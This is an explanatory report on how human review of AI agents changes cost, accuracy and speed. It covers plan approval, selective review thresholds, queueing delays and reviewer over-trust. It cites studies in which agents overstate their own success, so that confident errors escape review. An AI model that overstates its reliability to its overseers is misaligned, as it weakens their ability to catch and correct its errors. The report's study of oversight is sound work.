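# How human review changes the cost, accuracy and speed of work done by AI agents

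## What human review of an AI agent involves and how its effects are measured

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over several steps, using tools such as a web browser, files or code. It works in a loop, whereas a chatbot answers a question and stops. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes the loop as planning, acting, observing the result and adjusting until the task is done or the agent needs a person's answer. In human review, a person inspects the agent's plan, action or result at any point during or after the loop, and can approve, correct or reject it.

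Human review is older than AI agents. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) trace it to aviation, where an operator prevents harm, to autonomous weapons, where a person authorises the consequential act, and to machine learning, where people's answers become training data. The European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, but Mitchell and colleagues point out that having an overseer does not make the oversight reliable. Review always takes somebody's time, and whether it also improves the work has to be measured.

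### One task, from instruction to delivery

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) uses one example task throughout, a one-page brief that gives the revenue, net income and operating margin of three companies for the latest quarter. The paper puts the task at ninety minutes by hand. An analyst types the instruction, and the agent draws up a plan, opens each company's filing, copies the revenue and income, works out the margins, writes the page and perhaps emails it to the client. The agent can make a mistake at several of these steps and still produce a page that looks fine. It might copy the year-to-date figure instead of the quarter's, use another company's number, or swap two digits.

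The analyst can first step in when the agent proposes a plan. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a research prototype built at Microsoft that shows the plan as a list of plain-language steps. The user can edit them, and the agent does not start until the user accepts. An analyst might add "use the three months to June, not the half-year", which could avoid a rerun later. Approving a plan is weak evidence of review, though. *Waypoint* (2026) cites a deployed coding system whose engineers approved 82% of the plans it successfully generated, and cautions that approval alone does not establish how carefully anyone read them. Even a faultless plan for the brief does not prevent swapped digits in the work that follows.

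In the next kind of review, approval before action, the agent waits for a person's consent. Anthropic lets users of its products set each kind of action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block", so an agent may read a calendar freely but must ask before it sends an invitation. For the brief, the obvious action to require approval for is the email to the client. Approving every click would be tedious, and Anthropic reports that users sometimes tune out repeated prompts, so its coding agent can instead show the whole plan for approval at the start. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) observes that a request made after an irreversible action only notifies the person and gives them no control.

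A person can also take over while the agent is working. In an example from Mozannar and colleagues, an employee interrupts an agent that is booking a shuttle, picks a different seat in the agent's browser and hands control back. This kind of review requires somebody to be watching, and few people seem to do so. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced software developers, most of them at one large technology company, and found that they rarely monitored agents live. They set limits beforehand, planned with the agent and, above all, reviewed its output. Several treated the agent's plan as an accurate record of what it had done.

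In the last kind of review, the end-of-task check, a person reviews the finished result after the agent has stopped. For the brief, this means checking nine figures against three filings.

An office that produces hundreds of briefs a day may use selective review, which sends some results to a person and releases the rest unchecked. The review rate is the share that a person checks. Those results may be a random sample or cases that look suspicious. Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, distinguish reviews that the designers fixed in advance, reviews that the agent requests when it is unsure, and reviews that the coordinating software starts when it detects something unusual, such as rising costs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats some selection as unavoidable, since nobody can approve every action in a long chain, and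 recommends matching the review to the action's risk and reversibility.

Discussions of all these forms of review often use the phrases "in the loop" and "on the loop". *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) gives the clearest definitions. A person is "in the loop" if nothing takes effect without that person's contribution, and "on the loop" if the process runs by default but the person can stop or change it. The analyst is in the loop if the brief stays in the outbox until the analyst presses send, and on the loop if it goes out at five o'clock unless the analyst objects. Neither term describes how carefully the person reviews the work. An analyst on the loop who reads every figure and then lets the brief go out has reviewed it much better than an analyst in the loop who presses send without reading it.

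### The four outcomes

In Lijo's thought experiment, two analysts receive the same draft of the brief. One checks it against the filings, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads the draft, likes it and finishes in 6. Doing the work by hand takes 90 minutes, so the careful analyst saves 56 minutes and the quick one saves 84. Anyone who measures only time will prefer the quick analyst.

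The quick analyst's brief, however, goes out with two wrong figures that someone will eventually have to deal with. If that takes more than 28 minutes, the difference between the two analysts' times, the quick analyst has saved no time overall. The break-even error cost of a faster but less accurate way of working is the later loss from an error that would cancel out what the method saved. Over many briefs, the calculation also depends on how often drafts are wrong, which the next section covers. The quick analyst may have shown over-trust, which means believing that the agent errs less often than it does and so checking too little, but the times alone cannot show whether this happened.

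**Accuracy** is the error rate of the work as delivered. A mistake that remains in the delivered work is an escaped error. Counting escaped errors requires an independent audit. Under Lijo's conditions, the auditor examines the final product after the worker has finished, without knowing which way of working produced it, and counts as an error anything the task's owner would send back. The reviewers' own records cannot replace this audit. A log of corrections would show two errors for the careful analyst and none for the quick one, even though the quick analyst's work is less accurate. The error rate also depends on the unit counted. If two of the nine figures in a brief are wrong, the error rate is 22% by figure and 100% by brief.

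**Safety** concerns harmful or irreversible actions that the agent takes during a task. It needs its own measure because an accurate brief can still go to the wrong client, and a check at the end of the task would catch this too late. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled 998,481 tool calls, meaning single uses of a tool by an agent. About 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as an email to a customer, and 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. Anthropic's own model, Claude, made these classifications with a limited view of what Anthropic's customers did downstream. A rate of 0.8% is one call in 125, and a long task may involve hundreds of calls. Most emails to customers are presumably intended, however, so the figure measures exposure to harm rather than harm itself.

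**Labour cost** is labour time multiplied by the wage. Labour time is the minutes people spend on the task, including instructing the agent, checking its work and repairing it. At $60 an hour, the brief costs $90 by hand, $34 from the careful analyst and $6 from the quick one, excluding the cost of errors. The price of running the model, or inference cost, should be listed separately because organisations differ in how much they value a minute of labour. Inference cost can be substantial. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that at one software company, spending on AI tools per code change rose more than tenfold while changes per developer rose about 1.7 times.

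**Completion time** can mean labour time or elapsed time, and people often confuse the two. Elapsed time runs from the start of the task to delivery, including any wait for a reviewer. *NeuDiff Agent* (2026) separates them in a test on analysing neutron-scattering data. Elapsed time fell from 435 minutes by hand to between 87 and 94 minutes with the agent, depending on the model, and the logs divide each total into the user's time and the machine's. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), an agent ran for 93 seconds on an average standard web task while people intervened for only 24 seconds. Even so, they were neutral when asked whether they had finished sooner than they would have alone.

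Labour time can fall without work being finished any sooner. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models a team with a queue of tasks, each of which takes an hour by hand. With AI, a person spends half an hour checking each draft, and 15% of drafts later come back for repairs that average a little over two hours. Mean labour time drops to 51 minutes. If a new task arrives every two hours on average, the paper's formula gives a wait of 33 minutes before anyone starts a task by hand and 42 minutes with AI, because an occasional long repair delays every task behind it. The longer wait cancels out the nine minutes of labour saved, so elapsed time, including repairs, stays at about 93 minutes. When more than roughly three tasks arrive every four hours, the AI-assisted queue becomes the shorter one.

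Company records suggest that workers can produce more even when each piece of work takes longer to finish. He and colleagues estimate that developers' output rose by about half as they adopted AI and kept using it. Yet code changes that the company labelled as AI-authored took about 22% longer than others to go from first commit (the first saved version) to acceptance or closure, and the load on each reviewer doubled. The 22% figure is adjusted for author, month and size of change, but it is still only a correlation, because AI may have been used for the harder changes.

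### The three baselines

These outcomes mean little without a comparison. The three ways of working to compare are the agent alone, the person alone, and the person with the agent. A firm deciding whether to introduce an agent should compare the person with the agent to the person alone. A firm that already has the agent and is deciding whether to keep paying reviewers should compare the person with the agent to the agent alone.

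The same workflow can pass one of these tests and fail the other. Suppose that 10% of the briefs analysts write alone are faulty, compared with 2% of those the agent writes alone and 4% of those the agent drafts and analysts review. The reviewed briefs are faulty less than half as often as the analysts' own, but twice as often as the agent's unreviewed drafts, and each review takes half an hour. Even careful reviewers can make an agent's work worse. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that people reject correct recommendations because they do not understand them, and intervene in tasks that the AI already does better.

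Experiments show the same split. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61), a medium-sized gain. But the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse (0.18 to 0.52) than whichever of the two was better alone. The gain over people alone was large when the AI was better than the person, but not when the person was better. A reviewer has least to add when the AI is better. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* reports that human involvement often lowered performance in such cases, according to the same researchers' 2024 analysis of 106 earlier experiments.

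These averages cover many kinds of collaboration besides review, and many systems that are not agents. Results also vary so much between experiments that the averages predict little about any one workplace. Only 171 of the 1,955 results include a measurement of the AI working alone, so most of this research cannot show whether the person improved on what the AI would have done alone.

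## When checking every result is worth its cost

Every check takes time but is useful only if the result contains an error. Whether to check every result therefore depends on how long a check takes, how often the agent is wrong and how much trouble an uncaught error causes. Fairly simple formulas combine these quantities, although some are hard to measure.

### The limit on the speed-up

Suppose a task takes a person H minutes without an agent. With one, the person spends P minutes writing instructions, waits L minutes for a draft and checks it for V minutes. The task then takes at least P + L + V minutes, so the speed-up is at most H/(P + L + V), and any time spent repairing the draft reduces it further.

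The brief on three companies takes 90 minutes by hand. If the analyst spends 2 minutes on instructions, 4 minutes waiting and 20 minutes checking, the work can go at most 90/26, or about 3.5, times as fast. An agent that produced the draft instantly would raise the limit only to 4.1. Lijo points out that this is Amdahl's law, a 1967 result about computers. Under this law, the part of a job that a faster machine cannot speed up limits the gain on the whole job.

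The limit still applies to longer tasks if the work of instructing and checking grows with them. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) argues that it usually does. In Liang's model, human effort stays proportional to the size of a task whenever some of the task is new, because somebody has to decide what the result should be. Automatic tests can reduce the checking, but a person still has to make that decision. A programmer with good tests can leave a routine bug fix to the agent, but a person has to read a standard business report because there are no such tests for it.

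### OpenAI's GDPval figures

GDPval (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is an OpenAI benchmark that tests AI models on office work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks, which are based on their own jobs and cover 44 occupations. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals compared the models' work with an expert's without being told which was which.

The experts estimated that those 220 tasks took them an average of 404 minutes each, and colleagues in the same occupation checked the estimates. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, took about 4.5 minutes to produce the work, and graders took 109 minutes to assess it. The graders preferred GPT-5's draft 39% of the time.

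Dividing 404 by 4.5 gives a speed-up of 90. OpenAI's announcement described frontier models as "roughly 100x faster and 100x cheaper than industry experts", and Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) repeated the speed claim. That number covers only the time the model takes to write, and excludes the time a person takes to review the result.

Patwardhan and colleagues also calculated how long a task takes when an expert reviews each draft and redoes the work from scratch if the draft falls short. The average is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes, which is 1.12 times faster than working unaided. If the expert keeps asking for new drafts until one passes, the work is 1.39 times faster. The researchers think this estimate is too low, since people would improve their instructions after each failure and get quicker at reviewing.

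At the other extreme, Lijo supposes that repairs take no time. The task then takes 113.5 minutes, a speed-up of 3.56. This is the limit from the formula above, and better drafts from GPT-5 can't raise it as long as somebody spends 109 minutes checking each one.

Patwardhan and colleagues had other professionals rate a sample of the drafts that had lost to the expert's. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and the rest were usable or better. If reviewers in a real office redid only the bad and catastrophic drafts, about 18% of all drafts, the same arithmetic gives a speed-up of about 2.2. The office would have to accept some work that is weaker than its own expert's.

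A weak model can make the work slower. The graders preferred GPT-4o's drafts only 12.5% of the time, and the review-and-redo workflow ran at 0.87 times the expert's unaided speed. With a model as fast as GPT-5, the expert breaks even on time when 28% of drafts pass (113.5/404). A trial by the evaluation group METR, discussed in a later section, also measured a slowdown, with experienced programmers taking 19% longer when they used AI tools.

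The 109 minutes is a rough stand-in for review time. Graders were comparing two or more pieces of work on a task someone else had written, so a person reviewing a single draft of a familiar task might be faster. But the calculation leaves out the time spent writing instructions. GDPval's prompts contain the full context of each task, and GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut them to 42% of their length. Reviewing and redoing saves 44 minutes per task, so an expert who needs longer than that to write the prompt saves no time.

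These figures are from 2025, and models have improved much since then. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reports that its model beat or tied with the experts in 70.9% of comparisons, against 38.8% for GPT-5, at more than 11 times the experts' speed. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reports 84.9% for GPT-5.5. Neither announcement includes a new review time, and the later conference version of the paper by Patwardhan and colleagues repeats the original time. A newer ranking, in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, puts Claude Opus 5.5 first on that firm's version of GDPval, with an Elo score of 1,866, but Elo scores compare models with one another and do not show how many drafts an expert would accept.

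If review still takes 109 minutes and experts redo every draft that loses, GPT-5.2 makes the work about 1.5 times as fast. GPT-5.5 makes it about 2.4 times as fast, not counting its drafting time, which OpenAI does not report. A perfect model that answered instantly would make it only 3.7 times as fast. With GPT-5.5, review takes 109 of the remaining 170 minutes, so most of the time still to be saved is in review.

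### How long to check a draft

The GDPval calculation assumes that review takes a fixed amount of time and finds every problem. In Lijo's model, the reviewer chooses how long to check, and a longer check finds more of the problems.

A draft contains an error with probability q. If there is one, a reviewer who checks for V minutes finds it with probability 1 − exp(−V/k), where k is the average number of minutes it takes to find an error. The formula comes from search theory, which Koopman set out for the US Navy in the 1940s. It describes a searcher who looks steadily with no idea where the target is, so until they find it, their chance of finding it in the next minute stays the same. If k is 5, a reviewer finds 63% of errors in 5 minutes, 86% in 10 and 95% in 15.

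In Lijo's example, repairing an error found in review takes 10 minutes, while an error that escapes takes up 600 minutes later, so finding one saves 590 minutes. At the start of a check, the reviewer finds errors at a rate of q/5 per minute, where q is the agent's error rate. A minute of checking therefore saves 590 × q/5, or 118q, minutes on average. This is more than the minute spent only if q is above 1/118, or 0.85%. If the agent errs less often than this, checking its drafts takes more time than it saves. In general, the threshold is k/(c − R), where k is the 5 in q/5, c is the time lost to an escaped error and R is the time needed for a repair.

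When the agent errs more often than the threshold, the reviewer should keep checking until only 0.85% of drafts would still contain an undiscovered error. At that point, the remaining errors are too rare to justify another minute. The time needed is k × ln(q/threshold), where ln is the natural logarithm. For an agent that is wrong 10% of the time, this is 5 × ln(11.8), or about 12 minutes. Without any check, escaped errors would lead to an average loss of 60 minutes per draft. With the 12-minute check, the total time for checking, repairs and remaining errors falls to about 18 minutes.

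The table applies Lijo's formulas to several error rates. Its last two columns are for a reviewer who believes the agent errs a tenth as often as it does.

| Drafts with an error | Best checking time | Escaped errors | Checking time with over-trust | Escaped errors with over-trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 min | 0.85% | 6.3 min | 8.5% |
| 10% | 12.3 min | 0.85% | 0.8 min | 8.5% |
| 3% | 6.3 min | 0.85% | none | 3% |
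| 1% | 0.8 min | 0.85% | none | 1% |
| 0.5% | none | 0.5% | none | 0.5% |

As the agent's error rate falls from 30% to 1%, a well-informed reviewer saves 17 minutes per draft, but the client receives exactly as many errors as before (third column). The reviewer stops when so few errors remain that another minute of checking isn't worth the time, and a better agent's draft starts closer to that point. Fewer errors reach the client only once the agent is so reliable that the reviewer stops checking altogether. An organisation that upgrades its agent to get more accurate work may therefore get faster work instead.

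Making errors easier to find improves accuracy. If the agent put a link beside each figure to the right line of the filing, and this halved k to 2.5 minutes, the best checking time with 10% of drafts wrong would fall from 12.3 to 7.9 minutes, and escaped errors would fall from 0.85% to 0.42%. Halving the agent's error rate instead would cut the checking time to 8.9 minutes but leave escaped errors at 0.85%.

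In the 10% row, a reviewer who trusts the agent too much saves about 12 minutes on each draft but lets through ten times as many errors. After dealing with those errors, the organisation is 33.5 minutes per draft worse off. A reviewer who believes that the agent errs ten times more often than it does wastes only 7 minutes. When the error rate is uncertain, it makes sense to lean towards checking too much.

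An agent's error rate is usually uncertain. Lijo calculates that an organisation must audit 352 drafts of the same kind of task without finding an error to be 95% confident that the agent errs less than 0.85% of the time. At 20 minutes per draft, the organisation would spend about 117 hours checking before it could justify stopping.

Stopping human review may also leave reviewers less able to find errors later. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) models an organisation that decides how much to train its staff to find errors while an automated checker does most of the checking. With the most informative checker, only 0.7% of errors get through. If that checker suddenly fails, the staff miss 78.5% of errors, close to the 87.4% that untrained people would miss. Lijo's threshold does not account for this loss of skill, so an organisation that might need its reviewers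 again has a reason to keep some of them in practice.

### Where the model breaks down

Lijo assumes that a draft has at most one error that matters, that a repair always fixes it without adding another, and that the reviewer raises no false alarms. The reviewer also decides in advance how long to check and uses all of that time, even after finding an error. None of these assumptions is quite true of real reviewing, and some of the results depend on them.

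If the reviewer stops at the first error found, the rate of escaped errors is no longer constant. It rises from 0.60% when 30% of drafts are wrong to 0.84% when 2% are, so a better agent leads to slightly more escaped errors. The logarithmic formula for checking time also fails if detection follows a different curve, which is quite plausible. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) points out that a reviewer finds the obvious errors first, and that checking further means recalculating figures or asking a specialist, which gets steadily more expensive.

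The claim about over-trust is more robust. Lijo proves that, for any detection curve, lowering a reviewer's estimate of the error rate never makes them check longer or catch more errors. In simulations with two other curves, over-trust made review faster but less accurate in 11 of 12 comparisons and made no difference in the other.

The assumption most likely to fail in an office is that the reviewer bears the full loss from an escaped error, because often it falls on somebody else. If an error loses the organisation 600 minutes but the reviewer only 60, the reviewer's personal threshold for checking is 5/50, or 10%. The reviewer therefore loses nothing by never checking an agent that is wrong 10% of the time. Better information about the agent would not change this behaviour, even though it looks just like over-trust from outside. The reviewer would need a reason to care about the other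 540 minutes the organisation loses.

### A test on AI reviewers

Lijo tested two of the model's predictions on AI reviewers. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed drafts of the three-company brief and could look up any of the brief's nine figures in the companies' filings. Lijo planted one wrong figure in some of the drafts and told the reviewer to count each lookup as 3 minutes and each error it missed as 600 minutes. Checking all nine figures therefore counts as 27 minutes, which is worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts contain a wrong figure.

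When Lijo gave the reviewer the true error rate, it checked more figures as the rate rose, as the model predicts. But the formula predicts a gradual increase, whereas 96% of reviews covered either every figure or none, with the switch from none to all coming between error rates of 2% and 5%. A reviewer can check everything in a brief with nine figures, but may still miss something in an open-ended search.

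In the over-trust test, 30% of drafts were wrong, but Lijo told the reviewer that only 3% were. The reviewer made about seven fewer lookups per brief, and 22.5% of briefs went out with a wrong figure, compared with none when it had the true rate. It never missed an error in a line it had looked up. Adding a warning to treat the 3% as unverified barely helped. In many of the reviews, the reviewer called the 3% unverified and then checked nothing.

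This evidence comes from one AI model following costs that Lijo wrote into its instructions. It supports the logic of the over-trust result but doesn't show how people check.

### The break-even error cost

All these calculations require the cost of an escaped error, which organisations rarely know. They can avoid choosing a figure by calculating the break-even error cost. Over many tasks, this is the minutes saved per task divided by the extra escaped errors per task.

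Suppose an agent saves 18 minutes per task and lets through 3 extra errors per 100 tasks. Over 100 tasks it saves 1,800 minutes, so it breaks even if each extra error takes 600 minutes, or ten hours, to correct. The agent is worth using at a firm that can usually correct an error with an apologetic email, but not at one where each error means ten hours or more of rework.

By this measure, the over-trusting AI reviewer did badly. It saved about 21 minutes per brief but let through 22.5 extra errors per 100 briefs. That trade was worthwhile only if each error lost less than about 95 minutes, and the reviewer's instructions had set the loss at 600. Lijo calculates an even lower break-even point, about 48 minutes, for a well-known experiment with consultants, described in a later section.

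The same division gives the break-even figure for a slower but more accurate method. For the agent that is wrong 10% of the time, a 12-minute check adds about 13 minutes per draft, including repairs, and prevents about 9 errors per 100 drafts. The check is worth doing if an escaped error does harm equivalent to more than about 145 minutes of work. Many organisations could judge whether their errors are that harmful even if they could not put an exact figure on the harm.

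Measuring the extra errors is harder than measuring the minutes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in escaped errors from 2% to 5%, a trial needs nearly 600 tasks done each way, all independently audited. The formula also treats all minutes as equal, though ten minutes of a lawyer's time later may cost more than ten minutes of a junior analyst's time now.

### Waiting for a reviewer

So far a minute of checking has cost one minute. When results queue for a busy reviewer, it can delay delivery by far more.

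Suppose one reviewer takes 20 minutes per result on average, results arrive at random times, and reviews vary randomly in length. The average wait before a review starts is then 20 × u/(1 − u) minutes, by the standard formula for such a queue, where u is the share of time the reviewer is busy. The average wait is 80 minutes when the reviewer is busy 80% of the time, and rises to 380 minutes, most of a working day, at 95%.

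One of those two reviewers receives 2.4 results an hour and the other 2.85, a difference of only roughly one result every two hours. But a reviewer who is busy 95% of the time has almost no spare time to catch up after several results arrive together, so a backlog that builds up in one morning lasts for days. If every review took exactly 20 minutes, the waits would be half as long, but the wait at 95% would still be more than three hours.

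Small changes help a lot for the same reason. If the busier reviewer cuts the average review from 20 minutes to 18, the wait drops from 380 minutes to 106. Adding a second reviewer to share the queue instead would cut the wait to about 6 minutes, but the organisation would then be paying two reviewers who are each idle slightly more than half the time.

This queue would also get shorter if reviewers trusted the agents' work too much and began to skim it, so a shorter queue alone doesn't show that a team has solved the problem.

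### Checking each step or only the result

Longer tasks also raise the question of where to put the checks. If a task has 20 steps and the agent gets each one right 98% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all 20 right about 67% of the time (0.98^20).

If a person checks the work after every step and catches 80% of the errors, the chance of an uncorrected error at any one step falls from 2% to 0.4%, and the whole 20-step task comes out right 92% of the time (0.996^20). A single check at the end that finds each error with the same 80% probability also gives 92%, so the placement of the checks doesn't affect accuracy here.

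The equality depends on the reviewer catching mistakes as reliably at the end as after each step. An early mistake may be hard to spot in a finished page, which favours checking each step. But a reviewer who is interrupted 20 times may stop reading carefully, and one obviously wrong total at the end can expose several mistakes. If the final check catches 80% of faulty results, however many mistakes each contains, the success rate is 93%.

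The difference in time is larger. Twenty one-minute checks take 20 minutes even when nothing is wrong. A single check at the end may take less time, but an error at step 3 can spoil the next 17 steps, which somebody then has to redo. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) measured this trade-off on tasks of 8 to 16 steps in online shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Checking during the task cut completion time by an average of 13.5% compared with checking once at the end. It saved about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. Checks during a task are therefore most useful near the start, when an error can affect more of the later work.

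The placement of a check matters much more when an action is irreversible. Suppose step 7 emails the client, and the agent gets this step wrong 2% of the time, like any other step. Over 1,000 tasks, 20 clients receive a wrong email. A check right after step 7 or at the end may catch 16 of these mistakes, but the clients already have the emails. If a person approves each email before the agent sends it and catches the same 80% of errors, only 4 clients receive a wrong one. For a task with one irreversible step, an approval just before that step and a check at the end give most of the protection of 20 checks with only two interruptions.

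## Sending only some results to a reviewer

If an agent is right 80% of the time, four out of five checks find nothing to fix. Selective review is meant to avoid those checks. After the agent finishes its task, software compares a signal, such as the agent's stated confidence, with a threshold and sends the result to a person only if it scores below that.

The accuracy of the delivered work is then

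R = c·a + (1 − c)·h

where c is the share of results released unchecked, a is the accuracy of those results, and h is the accuracy of the others after review. The review rate is 1 − c.

Suppose reviewers check 30% of this agent's results, and 95% of those are right after review. With a useful signal, the released results might be 92% right, so R is 0.7 × 0.92 + 0.3 × 0.95, or 92.9%. With a useless signal, the released results are no better than a random selection, so they are 80% right and R is 84.5%. The reviewers do the same number of checks either way, but 71 errors per 1,000 results remain with the useful signal and 155 with the useless one.

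The agent makes 200 errors per 1,000 results. With the useful signal, 144 of these errors are among the 300 results sent to a person, compared with only 60 with the useless signal. To reach 92.9% with the useless signal, the organisation would have to review 86% of the results.

*Act or Escalate?* (2026) shows that an agent should release a result without review only if the result's chance of being right is above 1 minus the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error. If a review takes 20 minutes and an error that gets through takes up 600, the threshold is 96.7%. This rule assumes that the reviewer always gets the answer right and that the agent's probabilities are accurate. An agent that overstates its chances by ten points would release some results with only an 86.7% chance of being right. Releasing one of those results saves a 20-minute review but loses an average of 80 minutes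 to errors.

An organisation can test thresholds on cases with known answers instead of relying on the agent's probabilities. The signal then only has to rank the results, with lower scores for those more likely to be wrong.

### Why equally accurate agents need different amounts of review

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Scale AI, used this approach to compare 16 agent systems on 750 clinical-audit cases. In each case, the agent searches a patient's record to answer a question, such as whether someone in intensive care developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It answers yes, no or one of two kinds of "indeterminate", and states its confidence as a percentage.

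A threshold usually performs better on the cases used to choose it than on new ones, so the researchers chose each system's threshold on 375 cases and tested it on the other 375. When choosing, they aimed five percentage points above the target accuracy to allow for chance variation. A system passed the test only if they could be 95% confident that it met the target. One system, GLM-5.2, failed even though its estimated accuracy was 76.2% against a target of 76%, because its true accuracy could plausibly have been as low as 72.5%.

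Without review, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To meet the 76% target, a person had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's, which is 96 fewer reviews per 1,000 cases.

Sonnet 5 needed less review because its confidence was a better guide to its mistakes. In the half of cases where each system was most confident, Sonnet 5 was right 83.7% of the time and GPT-5.4 79.2%. AUROC, a common measure of this, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct result has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect signal gives 1. Sonnet 5 scored 0.681 and GPT-5.4 0.601, so neither system's confidence was an especially good guide to its errors. Across the 16 systems, accuracy and AUROC were almost uncorrelated, so ranking them by accuracy would not help an organisation find the agent that needs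 the least review.

The exact review rates are less reliable than the general point. Agents tend to repeat a few confidence values, so a threshold can move only in steps. Gemini-3.1-Pro used five values and could meet the target only by sending every case to a person. Qwen-3.7-Plus had the same accuracy as MiniMax-M3 and a better confidence signal, but it needed review on 61.9% of cases, against 33.9% for MiniMax-M3, because its nearest usable threshold overshot the target. Sonnet 5's advantage over GPT-5.4 is not explained by overshooting, since its delivered work was also more accurate (an estimated 85.6% against 82.8%). But the gap between their review rates roughly halves, to 46.9% against 41.6%, if a correct answer reached by a seriously faulty procedure counts as a failure.

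No clinician reviewed any of these cases. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that 90% of reviewed cases would end up right, which also means that no system could exceed 90% overall. They then repeated the calculation with other assumptions:

| Reviewed cases that end up right (assumed) | Review rate, GPT-5.4 | Review rate, Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 68.8% | 41.6% |
| 90% | 39.2% | 29.6% |
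| 100% | 27.2% | 25.6% |

With perfect reviewers, the two agents need almost the same amount of review, because each review adds so much accuracy that the quality of the signal hardly matters. With reviewers who are right 80% of the time, the amounts differ by 27 percentage points. The threshold has to give 81% accuracy on the first set of cases (the target plus the margin), which these reviewers could not reach even by checking everything. The released cases have to be accurate enough to raise the total to 81%, so the agent can release only those it is most likely to have got right. Under this assumption, nine of the 16 systems had to send every case to a person.

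An organisation therefore needs to measure its reviewers' accuracy as well as its agent's. The thresholds chosen for reviewers who are right 90% of the time would still have passed the test if reviewers were right at least 80.5% of the time when checking GPT-5.4's results, or at least 67.7% of the time when checking Sonnet 5's.

### Overconfident agents

Selective review can work even when an agent is overconfident. Suppose results with a stated confidence of 95% are right 70% of the time, and those at 80% are right 40% of the time. The agent is badly overconfident, but a threshold of 90% still separates the better results from the worse ones. A threshold doesn't help if the agent is equally confident about its successes and its failures.

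*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that agents overestimated how often finished code changes worked. The agents reviewed changes for 100 difficult programming tasks, each written by an agent built on the same model as the reviewer, and estimated the chance that each change worked. GPT-5.2-Codex predicted 73% success when the true rate was 35%, Gemini 3 Pro predicted 77% against 22%, and Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 61% against 27%. The estimates were also barely better than guessing at separating working changes from failing ones, with AUROC scores between 0.51 and 0.58.

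Telling the agents to look for bugs before giving an estimate helped somewhat. The share of failed changes they rated at least 70% likely to work fell from 72% to 45%, at about twice the cost. But GPT-5.2-Codex became less confident about all code, good or bad, so its estimates were no more useful for choosing what to review. The other two agents seemed to get better at telling good code from bad, though 100 tasks are too few to be sure.

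Newer agents may be better at this. The systems in the clinical-audit study had AUROC scores of 0.56 to 0.71, although the tasks were too different for a direct comparison. Training can also help. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes rewarding small models for confidence that matched the outcome. They became better at predicting early which tasks they would fail, but not which attempts at a given task would fail.

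An agent's confident errors are especially hard to catch when only some results are reviewed, because a rule based on confidence tends to release them without review. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) measured this problem in financial question answering. If reviewers can check 20% of answers, choosing at random would catch about 20% of the confidently wrong ones. Rules based on the models' outputs caught between 7% and 25%, so some did worse than chance. Probes that read the models' internal states caught 26% to 40%, but customers of a commercial model usually have no access to those states.

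Records of past corrections are easier to obtain. In *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication* (Oni, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5-mini divided the treatment histories of 136 cancer patients into successive lines of therapy, which clinicians had already done for the same patients. The model's errors clustered in a few kinds of decision. Treatment changes involving a stem-cell transplant made up 8.7% of all changes but 34% of the errors, because it was often unclear from the records why the patient had the transplant.

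Oni and colleagues scored each of the model's decisions by how often clinicians had overturned the model in similar cases, and updated the scores as more reviews came in. In simulations, clinicians who used these scores to select patients had to review 44.6% of them to reduce undetected errors to 5% of all patients. They had to review 62.2% when they used the model's stated confidence instead, and 81.9% when they selected patients at random. With a perfect signal, they would have had to review 29.8%. The simulations assumed that review corrected every error, so clinicians who make mistakes would have to review more patients.

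The clinical-audit study also suggests that the kind of case matters when choosing what to send to a reviewer. Chatrath and colleagues sent every "indeterminate" answer to a person and used confidence only for the others. This needed slightly less review on average (48.9% against 53.0%), because the agents' indeterminate answers were right only about half the time. The researchers had expected it to waste reviewers' time.

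### Using expert judgments to set the release rule

*Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) presents a way to choose a release rule using experts' judgments of the agent's work. In its set-up, one AI model writes an answer and a second model, the verifier, scores it from 0 to 1 and comments on it. The first model can revise its answer several times. The organisation decides what score counts as a pass and how many attempts to allow. If no answer passes, the task goes to a person.

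To make that decision, the organisation runs the models on pilot tasks, with a randomly chosen passing score for each task. An expert judges the first answer that passes. For every combination of passing score and attempt limit, the method calculates the probability of seeing so few errors if the true error rate were at or above the organisation's limit. It approves a combination only if this probability is very low, with a stricter cut-off to allow for testing many combinations at once. Among the approved combinations, it chooses the one that releases the most answers. If it approves none, every task goes to an expert.

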